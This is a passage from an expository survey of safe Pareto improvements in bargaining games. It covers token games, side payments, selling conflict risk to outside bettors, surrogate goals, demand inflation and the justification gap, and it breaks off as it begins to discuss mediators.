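Disarmament doesn't change the payoffs of the actions that remain, so it works only where those payoffs already have the right structure. They don't in the Demand Game, so a ban on armies alone would not be safe there.

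### Playing with tokens

Players who can also promise to act on the result of a token game have more freedom. In the token games that Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed, principals could give their agents any preferences over the tokens. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's version, players care about the tokens only because of the real actions that follow, so nobody has to check anyone else's preferences.

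They illustrate this with two countries that dispute a seaway newly opened by melting ice. Each can claim the whole seaway or only the disputed part, and can do so by announcement or by sending its navy. A country that alone claims the whole seaway causes international outrage and gets -10, while the other gets 10. Claiming the whole seaway is therefore strictly dominated, and by default the countries contest only the disputed part:

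| | Announce | Send navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Announce** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Send navy** | 5, 0 | -10, -10 |

Each country may expect to get 5, and no single agreement can give both more than 3.5. But they can agree to write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, reveal the papers together, and then act on a lottery that they have fixed in advance for each result. The average payoffs are:

| | Token announce | Token navy |
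|---|---|---|
| **Token announce** | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
| **Token navy** | 5, 2 | -4, -4 |

The token game changes every payoff v to 0.6v + 2, so it has the same structure as the dispute, and no result is worse for anyone. The improvement comes from outcomes that the countries would never reach by default. If both claim the whole seaway and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets -1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. When one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announce", both claim the whole seaway, and the one that wrote "navy" gets the naval role with probability 2/3. Its expected payoff is 2/3 × 8 - 1/3 = 5, and the other's is 1/3 × 8 - 2/3 = 2. If both write "navy", they have an even chance of joint control or war.

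Cryptography can replace the paper. Each side can commit to its token before seeing the other's, and each can contribute random digits to a draw that neither can control alone.

But these payoffs are averages. A country that would have won 5 for certain now gets either 8 or -1. If payoffs already reflect a principal's attitude to risk, the principal should not mind this gamble in advance, but after an unlucky draw it has a strong reason to break its promise. In the extended version of their paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider token games in which each result leads to one definite outcome. These games guarantee the exact payoffs but allow fewer improvements.

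### Why plain Chicken cannot be improved this way

A token game preserves the structure of the original only if it changes each player's payoffs linearly, from v to mv + b, with m above zero. An efficient outcome that the players might reach by default has to keep its payoffs, since any gain for one player would be a loss for the other. If two such outcomes have different payoffs, then m must be 1 and b must be 0 for each player, so the token game can't change any payoffs.

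In plain Chicken, the outcomes worth (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so 5m + b must equal 5 and m + b must equal 1. This gives m = 1 and b = 0, which means each driver must still lose 9 in a crash. Disarmament and changed instructions fail too, because the game has no spare actions that could be used to build a better copy.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game always has a token SPI if none of its possible default outcomes is efficient. If exactly one payoff pair is efficient, whether a token SPI exists depends on where that pair ranks for each player. If it ranks between the best and worst outcomes for both players, no token SPI exists, because tilting a line around a fixed middle point raises the payoffs on one side and lowers them on the other.

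### Revealing what one would have done

The players can avoid these limits if they can prove what they would have done by default. Two drivers could promise to both Swerve if both would have Dared, and otherwise to act as they would have anyway. This raises each driver's payoff from -9 to 3 when both would have Dared and leaves the other outcomes unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can make such promises, an SPI exists whenever the players might reach an inefficient outcome by default. Renegotiation programs rely on the same principle.

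The difficulty is proving what each driver would have done. If the drivers merely announced it, announcing "Dare" would earn 3 against Dare and 5 against Swerve, while announcing "Swerve" would earn only 1 and 3. Both would announce "Dare", and a driver who would have won 5 would get 3. The scheme is therefore safe only if the default is a fact that others can check. That might be the case if, for example, everyone knows that a player intends to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice in a forthcoming paper.

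Sometimes one player's default is enough to make an improvement possible. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 could promise that its robot will not steal but will work on whichever project it would have chosen if it were stealing. Player 1 would no longer need to give the robot invented payoffs.

The promises also differ in how much computation it takes to find out whether a game has an SPI:

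| Promise | What others must be able to check | Difficulty of deciding whether an SPI exists |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | That nobody takes a forbidden action | NP-complete, even if only one player disarms |
| Token game with lotteries | The tokens, the draw and the actions that follow | Polynomial time |
| Token game without lotteries | The tokens and the actions that follow | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
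| One player reveals its default | What that player would have done | NP-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete) |
| All players reveal their defaults | What every player would have done | Polynomial time |

With disarmament, even checking one proposed ban is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, which asks whether two networks are the same apart from their node names. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem, though most researchers doubt that it is NP-complete.

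Token games with lotteries are easier because linear programming can search all the possible lines at once. But there may be no best SPI, because the ideal might be a line with m = 0, which gives a player the same payoff whatever happens and so removes all its incentives. The players can get as close to that line as they like without reaching it.

### Burning money and paying each other

In a follow-up paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld extend token games to players who can also promise to destroy or transfer some of their payoffs. Their main example is Chicken with Concede, in which player 2 has a third action:

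| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Swerving strictly dominates conceding, so by default the players face ordinary Chicken. A concession would produce a total payoff of 8 instead of 6, but an ordinary token game can't use it. The outcome worth (1, 5) is still efficient, so it can't change. Because 1 lies between player 1's best and worst payoffs, none of player 1's other payoffs can change either, and player 1 must still get -9 after a token crash. Only a crash with certainty gives player 1 exactly -9, and it also gives player 2 -9.

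Letting players destroy some of their own payoff, called burning money, removes this obstacle. Suppose player 2's payoffs change from v to 0.75v + 1.25, while player 1's stay the same. A token crash must now be worth -9 to player 1 and -5.5 to player 2. The players can really crash with probability 17/24 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an average of -5.5. Player 1 then destroys 3.5 of its own payoff, which leaves it with -9, the same as after a crash in the original game, while player 2 is 3.5 better off. Lotteries that include the concession provide the other payoffs.

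It is odd to ask this of player 1, who destroys value and gains nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that whenever a two-player game has no ordinary token SPI, burning money can make only one of the players better off.

Payments do more. If the players can pay each other, both players' payoffs can change from v to 0.5v + 2.5:

| | Token Dare | Token Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token Dare** | -2, -2 | 5, 3 |
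| **Token Swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

After any result except a token crash, player 1 really Dares, player 2 really Concedes, and player 1 pays player 2 3, 4 or 5 of the 8 it has won, depending on the tokens. After a token crash, they really crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both Swerve. A player who would have won 5 still gets 5, one who would have yielded gets 3 instead of 1, and in a conflict each player loses 2 on average instead of 9.

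They cannot remove all the harm from conflict, because that harm is what makes a player yield. A rule that treats both players alike must leave the winner with at least 5, so 5m + b ≥ 5. The two payoffs after one player yields can total at most 8, so 6m + 2b ≤ 8. Together, these inequalities require m to be at least 1/2 and the payoff from a token crash, b - 9m, to be at most -2.

Payments can help even when no action is dominated. Most earlier methods cannot, except in the simple case where one agreed outcome is at least as good for everyone as anything they might get by default. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show this with a version of plain Chicken in which player 1 gets 6 instead of 5 for daring while player 2 swerves. Only that outcome, worth (6, 1), now reaches the highest total of 7. If player 2 wins the token game, the players can carry out that outcome and have player 1 pay player 2 4,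 which leaves them with 2 and 5 instead of 1 and 5. Each of player 1's payoffs changes from v to 0.8v + 1.2, so a crash gives it −6 instead of −9. Player 2's payoffs do not change, so the whole gain goes to player 1, who already had the advantage.

In general, an SPI with payments exists if no possible default outcome has the highest total payoff in the game. One also exists if some player gets the same payoff in every default outcome with the highest total, provided that this is the player's best or worst default payoff and that the player's default payoffs are not all equal. In the symmetric version of Chicken, three outcomes tie for the highest total, 6, and each player gets 1 in one of them, 3 in another and 5 in the third, so payments achieve nothing.

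The theory assumes that players can transfer any amount without loss and that they value it equally. This may be nearly true for two firms in a commercial dispute, but it is much harder to defend when the stakes are lives or national status.

### Selling the loss to an outsider

Symmetric Chicken can still be improved if someone outside the game will buy a bet on it. The scheme works like this:

1. The drivers agree to play Chicken with tokens and then both Swerve, whatever the tokens show. This always produces a total of 6.
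2. They promise to make payments afterwards that leave each of them with what the same result would have given them in real Chicken. Any money left over goes to the holder of a security.
3. They sell the security to an outside bettor and split the price equally.

If both drivers play "Dare", causing a token crash, each gets 3 from swerving and pays 12 to the security's holder, which leaves each driver with -9 and gives the holder 24. The security pays nothing after any other result, because the drivers' total is already 6. A bettor who expects the mixed equilibrium puts the chance of a token crash at 1/36 and values the security at 24/36, or 2/3. If the bettor pays that price, the drivers' total expected payoff rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest total in the game.

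For the bettor, this is an ordinary gamble and not an SPI, because the bettor loses the purchase price if there is no token crash. The drivers keep the risks they already had. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the arrangement the reverse of insurance, because the drivers receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly. The more likely the bettor thinks a crash is, the more the bettor will pay and the better protected the drivers are. At a price of 2/3, each driver ends a token crash with about -8.67 instead of -9. A bettor who thought a crash had a 50% chance would pay up to 12, and at that price each driver would end a token crash with -3.

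Selling the security could change how the drivers play, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld need three assumptions to prevent this:

- Before the sale, the players commit to nothing except the token game. Otherwise they could raise the price by committing to strategies that make a crash more likely.
- The bettor has no contact with the players apart from buying the security. A bettor who could influence them would profit by provoking a crash.
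- The players learn nothing about each other from the price. A third party can hold the money and keep the amount secret until the game is over.

Under these assumptions, the scheme works in almost every game where the total payoff depends on what the players do. It needs only a bettor who thinks every possible default outcome has some chance of happening. If nobody is willing to estimate the odds, two groups playing unrelated games can instead swap securities, so that each group receives whatever surplus the other gives up. Each group's gain then depends on chance.

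The hardest promise to keep is the promise to pay after a token crash. Nobody has been hurt, but each driver owes 12 to a stranger. Both drivers would be better off cancelling the contract, so someone else must be able to enforce it.

### When someone else chooses the game

An outsider can also help by choosing which game the parties play, in which case the parties need not promise anything. In their 2025 paper on choosing between games, Oesterheld and Conitzer compare three versions of Chicken. The first has an extra, strictly dominated action, the second removes that action, and the third has the same structure as the second but changes each payoff x to 2x + 4. Outcomes of the first game can be matched to outcomes of the third by deleting the dominated action and then relabelling. Each outcome of the third game is better for both players than the matching outcome of the first, so an outsider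 who wants to help both should choose the third over the first, without needing to predict who will yield.

The chooser may have other aims, such as profit when designing an auction. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore define safe improvements for any ranking of outcomes, even one that leaves some pairs unranked. They compare this definition to dominance in decision theory, the principle of choosing an option that is at least as good as another in every possible state of the world. Here, each state is a complete account of how the agents would play every game.

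Assumptions about play need not match outcomes one to one. Consider two versions of a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best by choosing a risky action together but can also play it safe:

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 8, 8 | 0, 4 |
| **Safe** | 4, 0 | 7, 7 |

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky** | 9, 8 | 1, 3 |
| **Safe** | 4, 1 | 7, 7 |

The risky action is more attractive to both players in the second version. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that a player who would take the risk in the first version would therefore also take it in the second, while one who would play safe in the first might do either. This doesn't make the second version a safe improvement, because two players who would both have played safe in the first might now choose different actions and get 1 and 3 instead of 7 each.

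If we also assume that the players always reach an equilibrium in which neither randomises, such mismatches cannot occur. Payoffs of (7, 7) can then only stay the same or become (9, 8), and (8, 8) can only become (9, 8), so the second version is a safe improvement. But Oesterheld and Conitzer themselves find this assumption questionable in games with several equilibria. A stronger assumption about play makes more improvements provable, but it can also be false in more cases.

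### How often does an improvement exist?

To compare the methods, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, deleted strictly dominated actions, and looked for the SPI with the largest expected gain in total payoff. They treated all the outcomes left after deletion as equally likely. The average gains below count games without an SPI as zero:

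| Method | Games with an SPI | Average gain in total payoff | Games in which each player can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agreed outcome or lottery | 7.5% | 0.044 | 7.5% |
| One agreed outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 0.050 | 10.1% |
| Changed instructions | 6.4% | 0.042 | 6.4% |
| Changed instructions, with duplicate actions | 7.4% | 0.048 | 7.4% |
| Changed instructions, with payments | 12.1% | 0.053 | 12.1% |
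| Token game | 9.0% | 0.046 | 8.0% |
| Token game, with burning | 10.6% | 0.049 | 8.0% |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3% | 0.151 | 13.3% |

Token games with payments produce SPIs about five times as often as ordinary token games. These SPIs are smaller, with an average gain of about 0.33 compared with 0.51, but they are common enough that the average gain across all games is more than three times as large. Most of the extra SPIs help only one player. In 33% of all games, only one of the two players can gain anything from a token game with payments. If both players must benefit before they will sign, an acceptable SPI exists in 13.3% of games with payments, compared with 8.0% for ordinary token games.

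The results depend somewhat on which actions the players are sure to avoid. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tried deleting actions that do worse than some random mixture of other actions. This raised the share of games with an SPI by 11% to 54% in relative terms, depending on the method. For token games with payments, the share rose from 46% to 52%. Results were similar when payoffs were drawn from a normal distribution.

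Payments also make it harder to choose among SPIs, because players who can pay each other can also disagree about how to divide the gain. In games where each player can gain, the players prefer different SPIs 39% of the time with ordinary token games and 63% of the time when payments are added. When they disagree, a player who accepts the other's favourite gets on average only 15% of its own largest possible gain without payments, and 9% with them. With changed instructions and no payments, the players disagree in only 3% of the games where each can gain, and a player who accepts the other's favourite still gets 46% of its largest gain. Adding payments to changed instructions raises the rate of disagreement to 61% and cuts that player's share of its largest gain to 7%.

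### From random games to real disputes

The low rates for the older methods partly reflect how seldom random games contain dominated actions. With independent payoffs, a given action strictly dominates another with probability 1/8 in a 3×3 game but only 1/512 in a 9×9 game. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) proves that almost all actions survive deletion when both players have many actions. Methods that build a better game out of deleted actions then have few or no actions to use.

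Real disputes may be quite different. Countries have options that they avoid only because they distrust each other, such as disarming, and the Demand Game shows how useful such options can be. In real games, one player also often has more actions than the other, as when a buyer names a price and a seller can only accept or refuse. Alon and colleagues find that deletion is far more effective in such games. If one player has two actions and the other has nine, on average fewer than three of the nine survive even the first round of deletion. The experiment always gave both players the same number of actions, so it may understate how often the older methods help.

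It may also overstate what the agents can do. Alon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely manage more than two rounds of deletion. An SPI that depends on more rounds is safe only if the agents reason further than that.

The 46% rate for payments may not carry over to real disputes, because random payoffs almost never tie. Many disputes are about dividing something of fixed value, so every peaceful outcome may have the same total payoff. Symmetric Chicken has such a tie, and payments cannot improve it. If player 1's payoff for winning rises from 5 to 5.01, the tie disappears and an SPI exists, but it only raises player 1's crash payoff from -9 to about -8.97. The experiment would still count this as an SPI because it counts any gain above one billionth.

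Researchers who test algorithms for finding equilibria have run into similar problems. *Run the GAMUT*, by Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, found that the performance of these algorithms varied surprisingly widely between families of games. *GUARD* (2025), which builds test games from public data on security problems, reports that random games can behave in degenerate ways that more structured games do not. A comparable test for SPIs would use payoffs estimated from actual trade disputes, lawsuits or military crises. It would also have to weight outcomes by their likelihood, because the value of an SPI in a game like Chicken depends mostly on how often the players would otherwise crash.

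## Why might a principal refuse an improvement that is called safe?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiment, like the rest of the theory, compares outcomes with and without an SPI on the assumption that the parties bargain the same way in both cases. But adopting an SPI may change how they bargain. A principal's rivals may demand more if it adopts one, and the principal may demand more itself because it expects any conflict to be milder. So even if an SPI is better for everyone than a fixed default, a principal may still have reason to refuse it.

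### Milder conflicts and bolder demands

In an invented example, two parties must divide 100. Each believes that the other will always accept a demand for 50 and will accept a demand for 60 with probability 0.8. If a demand fails, the parties enter a conflict and both get 0. A demand for 60 is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48 on average, so each party demands 50 and gets it.

Suppose the parties adopt an SPI that raises the payoff from conflict to 20 each and changes nothing else. For any pair of demands, both parties do at least as well as before. But a demand for 60 is now worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52, so both parties demand 60. The demands add up to 120, so the parties end up in conflict and each gets 20 instead of 50.

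The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risks when they are insured against part of the loss. Without the SPI, a party demands 60 only if it puts the chance of success above 5/6, or about 83%. With the SPI, 75% is enough. The SPI therefore raises the demands only of parties whose confidence is between 75% and 83%. Less confident parties still demand 50, and more confident ones would have demanded 60 anyway. When two of these more confident parties meet, the SPI raises their payoffs from 0 to 20, as intended.

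The SPI's overall effect depends on how many parties fall between the two thresholds. Each party gains 20 from a conflict that the SPI makes milder and loses 30 from one that it causes, so the SPI does more harm than good if it causes more than two new conflicts for every three that would have happened anyway. Renegotiation can guarantee that nobody does worse than by surrendering completely, but this doesn't protect the parties here, because complete surrender gives a party 0 and both parties get 20.

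### Kovařík's caravan

Vojta Kovařík made this objection formally in 2021, and the Center on Long-Term Risk still cites it in its 2026 agenda. His main complaint is that the usual model leaves out the choices that principals make in anticipation of an SPI. He imagines a Surrogate Fairy who appears unexpectedly after the principals have sent out their agents and can no longer influence them. She offers a contract that replaces some bad outcomes with outcomes that are better for everyone, and the principals have every reason to sign. But if they had known that she was coming, they might have sent different agents.

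In Kovařík's example, a merchant sends a caravan through a forest where bandits demand a share of the goods. By default the bandits are armed, and the caravan gives in. Under an SPI, the bandits would come unarmed, and the caravan would respond to them as it responds to armed bandits. The merchant chooses the caravan's instructions, and the bandit leader chooses whether to use the SPI. The merchant's payoff comes first:

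| | Armed demand | Unarmed demand under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| **Caravan gives in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Caravan resists** | -2, -2 | 9, -1 |

Whatever the merchant has told the caravan, both sides do better under the SPI. The bandits gain exactly 1 either way, so using it is strictly dominant for them. But a merchant who expects unarmed bandits gets 9 by telling the caravan to resist and only 4 by telling it to give in. In the game's only equilibrium, the bandits use the SPI, the caravan resists, and the bandits get -1 instead of the 3 they would have had without the SPI. If the merchant can find out the bandits' choice before instructing the caravan, the bandit leader should refuse the SPI.

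Few people would mind if the bandits did badly, and Kovařík adds that the bandits might give up and become farmers. But the same payoffs could describe rangers who keep the forest free of monsters in return for a share of the goods. If the rangers can earn 1 by quitting, they quit once caravans stop paying. The merchant then stops trading and gets 0, whereas both sides would have had 3 if nobody had thought of the SPI.

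Agents can become more aggressive even if no principal plans it. Suppose many merchants use AI agents and keep the ones that earn the most. Once SPIs are common, aggressive agents will earn more than before, so merchants will end up with more of them. Rivals would find this drift very hard to detect.

The caravan's promise to treat unarmed bandits like armed ones does not protect the bandits, because a caravan that resists everybody also keeps that promise. To protect them, the merchant must promise to work out the best response in a world where all bandits are armed, and then to use that response against unarmed bandits too. Kovařík accepts that this second promise would answer the objection, but he doubts that people can make it, because a world without SPIs might have developed so differently that nobody can say what the merchant would have done there. He finds such a promise more realistic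 for very advanced AI systems.

Concession equivalence has the same gap, since a target that ignores all threats satisfies it. A threatener also needs some assurance that the target did not become more stubborn because it expected the threats to be harmless.

### Three risks of taking part

The Center on Long-Term Risk lists three risks that could put a principal off an SPI, even when every party is able to carry it out:

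- A rival that takes part in the SPI may demand more.
- A rival that refuses to take part may demand more from those who are willing.
- The parties may insist on different SPIs.

In the caravan example, the rival takes part and bargains harder. The natural remedy is conditional participation: a principal takes part only if the rival demands no more than it otherwise would have. In the example with 100 to divide, a party would get the milder conflict only if it had kept its demand at the old level. A party that raised its demand to 60 would again face a conflict worth 0 and expect 48, so it would go back to demanding 50. The repair proposed for the renegotiation theorem follows this pattern.

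Conditional participation has no effect on a rival that refuses the SPI, since that rival would not get the milder conflict anyway. In the invented example, suppose such a rival believes that parties willing to use SPIs give in more easily than others and accept a demand for 60 nine times out of ten. It then expects an average of 54 from demanding 60, so it makes that demand, though it would have demanded only 50 from anyone else. If the belief is wrong, the principal faces a real conflict that it would have avoided by showing no interest in SPIs.

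DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that rivals will not bargain harder against them for using SPIs. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a rough argument for this assumption. If a principal offers a fallback only to rivals that do not bargain harder against SPI users, a rival that does so loses the fallback, which defeats the purpose of bargaining harder. This is a good argument about rivals that want the fallback. For other rivals, one must argue that a principal whose demands have not changed is no softer than before, so a rival that studies its policy closely will find nothing new to exploit.

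But the rival may not study the policy closely. The Center credits James Faville and Lukas Finnveden with the objection that agents may base their demands on crude facts about each other, such as whether the other side uses SPIs at all. They may do so deliberately, because an agent that adjusts its demands to the fine details of its rivals' policies gives those rivals a reason to design the details to exploit it. So the assumption depends on how potential rivals form their opinions, which a principal can't control by writing its own instructions more carefully. This risk has the weaker answer of the two that involve higher demands.

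### The same demands as in what other situation?

Conditional participation requires a principal to decide whether a rival is demanding more than it "otherwise would have". The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two meanings of this phrase. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart had not taken part in the SPI. It satisfies foreknowledge independence if it makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that its counterpart would not take part.

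In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. This agent satisfies participation independence and violates foreknowledge independence. The table compares it with two other agents:

| | Counterpart takes part | Counterpart unexpectedly refuses | Agent knew of the refusal in advance |
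|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfies both conditions** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Satisfies only participation independence** | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| **Satisfies neither** | 60% | 50% | 50% |

More formally, let f be the SPI and pᵢ the program to which agent i applies it. Participation independence and foreknowledge independence both require f to leave the demands in pᵢ unchanged. Participation independence also requires pᵢ to be the program agent i would have chosen if the other agents had used their original programs without f. Foreknowledge independence instead requires pᵢ to be the program agent i would have chosen if it had believed the other agents would use their original programs without f. The Center calls these working definitions and is not sure it will keep them.

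If an agent satisfies participation independence, it makes the same demands of a counterpart that agrees to the SPI as of one that refuses, so agreeing does not weaken the counterpart's bargaining position. The condition is easy to meet in the setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues study. The players choose their programs independently, so neither can raise its demands in response to the other's choice, and a renegotiation program keeps the demands of its default program. Together with the assumptions about punishment, this is enough for each player to prefer taking part.

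Participation independence alone does not prevent demands from rising. In the example with 100 to divide, both parties satisfy it when they demand 60. They raise their demands because they expect a milder conflict, before either has seen whether the other will take part. Only foreknowledge independence rules this out, because each party would have demanded 50 if it had known that a conflict would yield 0.

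The Center says that some researchers consider it important to require foreknowledge independence, but that the precise argument for it is unclear. The requirement does protect an agent's dealings with parties that don't use SPIs. For example, an agent might demand 60 from everyone because it counts on a milder conflict. Against a rival that refuses the SPI, it can expect only 48, and it runs a 20% risk of a full conflict that it would otherwise have avoided.

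A principal might also insist on foreknowledge independence to discourage rivals from raising their demands. But following through would hurt the principal. If the rival has already demanded 60 and the principal 50, their demands are incompatible, and the principal gets 0 instead of 20 by refusing the SPI. The rival may therefore doubt that the principal will refuse. The principal would have to commit to refusing before the rival sets its demand, and that commitment is itself a threat of a worse conflict.

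Checking foreknowledge independence is also much harder than reading a program. A rival's toughness may come from decisions made years before. The Center quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to have an AI system manage their resources in 20 years. Because they know they will be using surrogate goals, they make many choices differently in the meantime, such as how to train their AI systems. That person's rival would have to work out what all those choices would have been without that knowledge. The Center also traces the idea to Baumann's requirement that a surrogate goal leave threats exactly as attractive as before, which he calls threatener-neutrality.

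Oesterheld is more optimistic than Kovařík about self-contained disputes. He imagines two parties who pay their lawyers according to an SPI's invented payoffs, as the parliaments could pay their commissions. The lawyers then have a reason to ignore a client who begs them never to give in. A client could get around this by hiring a more aggressive lawyer for the occasion. Oesterheld acknowledges the problem, but notes that clients may send their usual lawyer, and that it is hard to tell how aggressive different lawyers are.

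### Adopting the surrogate goal first

Another way to keep demands from rising is to let an agent that already has a surrogate goal set them. In the example with 100 to divide, suppose the SPI replaces a real conflict with a harmless one worth 20 to each principal. An agent with a suitable surrogate goal values the harmless conflict at 0, the same as the real one. It calculates that a demand for 60 is worth 48, so it demands 50 instead, as its principal would have done without the SPI. If both principals delegate to agents like this, each gets 50. If the principals set the demands themselves, they value the harmless conflict at 20, demand 60, and end up with 20 each.

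The order of decisions is therefore crucial. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites Oesterheld's view that a principal should adopt the surrogate goal before deciding whether to make any other commitments. Adopting the goal gives an agent a stake in the harmless conflicts that its demands may cause, and whoever sets the demands before then lacks that stake.

Surrogate goals may also be easier to verify than renegotiation programs. A renegotiation program must respond to what a rival's program would have done against other programs. With a surrogate goal, a rival might only need to check that the agent has the goal and that its principal has left all the bargaining to it. The Center lists this as an open question. In a discussion of Macé and colleagues' account, one of them expects that a similar argument with different assumptions would show that a single agent has an incentive to adopt a surrogate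 goal on its own, but they have not published a proof.

The benefit of adopting a surrogate goal first depends on how early the principal can do it. A newly built AI system could have a surrogate goal before it makes any decisions, but a state or a large firm has already chosen its allies, weapons or negotiators, perhaps expecting conflicts to be mild. Adopting a surrogate goal does not undo these choices. The principal must also resist interfering later. If it still believes that a demand for 60 will succeed 80% of the time, it prefers demanding 60 to the 50 that its agent demands, so it has a reason to overrule the agent just when the arrangement depends on leaving the agent alone.

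### The justification gap

Oesterheld has raised a different difficulty, which the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses as the justification gap. An SPI is better than the default instructions, which gives a principal a reason to reject the default. But principals have many other instructions to choose from, and being better than the default is not a reason to choose the SPI over all of them.

The argument for an SPI shows that the new game Γˢ is at least as good for everyone as the original game Γ under every way of playing, Π, that satisfies the assumptions. It does not show that Γˢ is at least as good as some third game Γ* for every Π. In the Demand Game, for instance, Aliceland's parliament could publicly order its commission to make an armed demand, whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia responds by refraining, Aliceland gets 2. If both commissions play the disarmed game instead, Aliceland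 gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on how they bargain. To compare the two instructions, the parliament would have to estimate how Bobbesia will respond and how the commissions will play, and SPIs are supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

An SPI can be a program equilibrium, but that only makes it stable once both parliaments have chosen it, so the gap remains. The gap matters least for a principal that would otherwise have told its agent to play the game as well as it can, because the SPI is then better than what would have happened. But a parliament that is debating complicated conditional instructions is already considering alternatives to that simple order.

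One reply is to use the broader definition by DiGiovanni and colleagues, in which an SPI is a transformation f of the parties' programs p:

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p) for every p.

No program is then special as the default. If Aliceland would rather have submitted "make an armed demand, whatever happens" than played the disarmed game, it can keep that order as the default in a renegotiation program and add a rule that replaces a war with something better. Every instruction that a principal might prefer to the SPI can be improved in the same way.

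This is a good answer to Oesterheld's question. It does not show that each party will want to transform its program when it cannot be sure that the others will do the same, and DiGiovanni and colleagues still need their assumptions about punishment to show that. It also does not prevent demands from rising. Raising the payoff from conflict from 0 to 20 is an SPI in this broad sense, because it is at least as good for both parties at every pair of demands. The parties still end up with 20 instead of 50, because they choose a different p when they know that f will apply to it. A guarantee about every p compares f(p) only with the same p, so a principal cannot use it to predict which p its rival will choose.

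Oesterheld's advice to adopt surrogate goals before making other decisions comes from a proposed solution to the justification gap that he calls decision factorization. Instead of choosing among all possible instructions at once, the principal decides whether to adopt the surrogate goal and then decides everything else. If those later decisions would be much the same either way, the principal only has to compare having the goal with not having it. The proposal therefore relies on something close to foreknowledge independence.

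### Which safe improvement?

Even principals who trust each other not to raise their demands may disagree about which SPI to adopt. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. Consider two drivers in the game of Chicken who can prove what they would have done by default and want to replace a crash, worth -9 to each, with something better. They could both swerve and get 3 each, or agree that one driver yields, with payoffs of (5, 1) or (1, 5). Each replacement is an SPI. But the first driver prefers (5, 1) and the second prefers (1, 5), so they still disagree about who should yield. If each insists on their favourite, they have no agreed replacement and they crash.

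Kovařík shows that a game like Chicken can turn into the Nash demand game in this way. In that game, each of two players names a share of a prize, and both get nothing if the shares add up to more than the whole. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly the whole is an equilibrium. An equal split stands out when the players' positions are symmetric, but in most disputes they are not. Kovařík adds that parties who deal with each other repeatedly may turn down an SPI that would benefit them, hoping to convince others that they need to offer a better one next time.

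Even a principal's least favourite SPI is at least as good for it as the default. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player could therefore accept whichever SPI the others demand, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention this idea but do not rely on it. This approach prevents a deadlock if only one side is accommodating, though the other side may then take the whole gain.

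Accommodating a rival is also dangerous if default play can change. Suppose the second driver accepts (5, 1) as the replacement for a crash. The first driver now gets 5 from daring whether the second driver dares or swerves, so it has no reason to swerve. The second driver would have won some of the time by default, but now it always loses. The improvement is safe for a fixed pair of choices, but not when the first driver changes its choice in response. This is an extreme form of demand inflation, because the first driver gets as much from conflict as from winning.

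The partial solution by DiGiovanni and colleagues avoids this because each player's added fallback gives the rival no more than the rival would get by surrendering completely, unless the rival would have had more anyway. In Chicken, the second driver would offer the first only 1 after a crash, so the first driver still has a reason to settle for more. According to Macé and colleagues, in 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky described a procedure that produces the same minimum payoffs for agents with different ideas of fairness, but he did not prove that each agent would want to join it.

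A player might prefer a program that, after a failure, proposes only the player's favourite outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the player can still include the modest fallback in its default program. If the rival rejects the favourite outcome, the result is whatever the default programs would have reached with that fallback included.

The parties can still dispute everything above what each would get by surrendering completely. In Chicken, each driver can count on 1 if the theorem's assumptions hold, which leaves 4 of the total of 6 in dispute. This remaining problem is less dangerous than the original one, because failure now means missing a gain rather than risking the worst conflicts. It is also common, at least in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's random games when the players can pay each other.

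Kovařík suggests leaving the choice to a third party. The third party could propose a single SPI that each side can accept or reject, or hear each side's private information and choose an improvement that suits both, without revealing in advance which outcomes it will replace. This prevents the two sides from making rival proposals, but they may still disagree about which third party to use. One third party might favour equal gains, and another might favour the side with less to lose from a conflict.

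## How does a mediator raise cooperation while leaving players free to opt out?

A third party can propose a safe Pareto improvement, and it can also make moves for the parties that ask it to. Game theorists call a third party that makes such moves a mediator, whereas an ordinary mediator only helps people reach an agreement. The game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz define a mediator as one that chooses actions only for the players who delegate to it, and its choice may depend on who has delegated. The players may be principals or the agents that act for them.

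*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* formally defines a mediator as a set of plans, with one plan ψ(T) for every group T of players that might delegate. Each plan is a probability distribution over the joint actions of the group's members. Every player either picks an action from the original game or delegates to the mediator. If the players in T delegate, the mediator draws their actions from ψ(T), and everyone else plays the action they picked.

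A mediator has more power than an adviser and less than an arbitrator or a central planner:

| Third party | What it does | What a player who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
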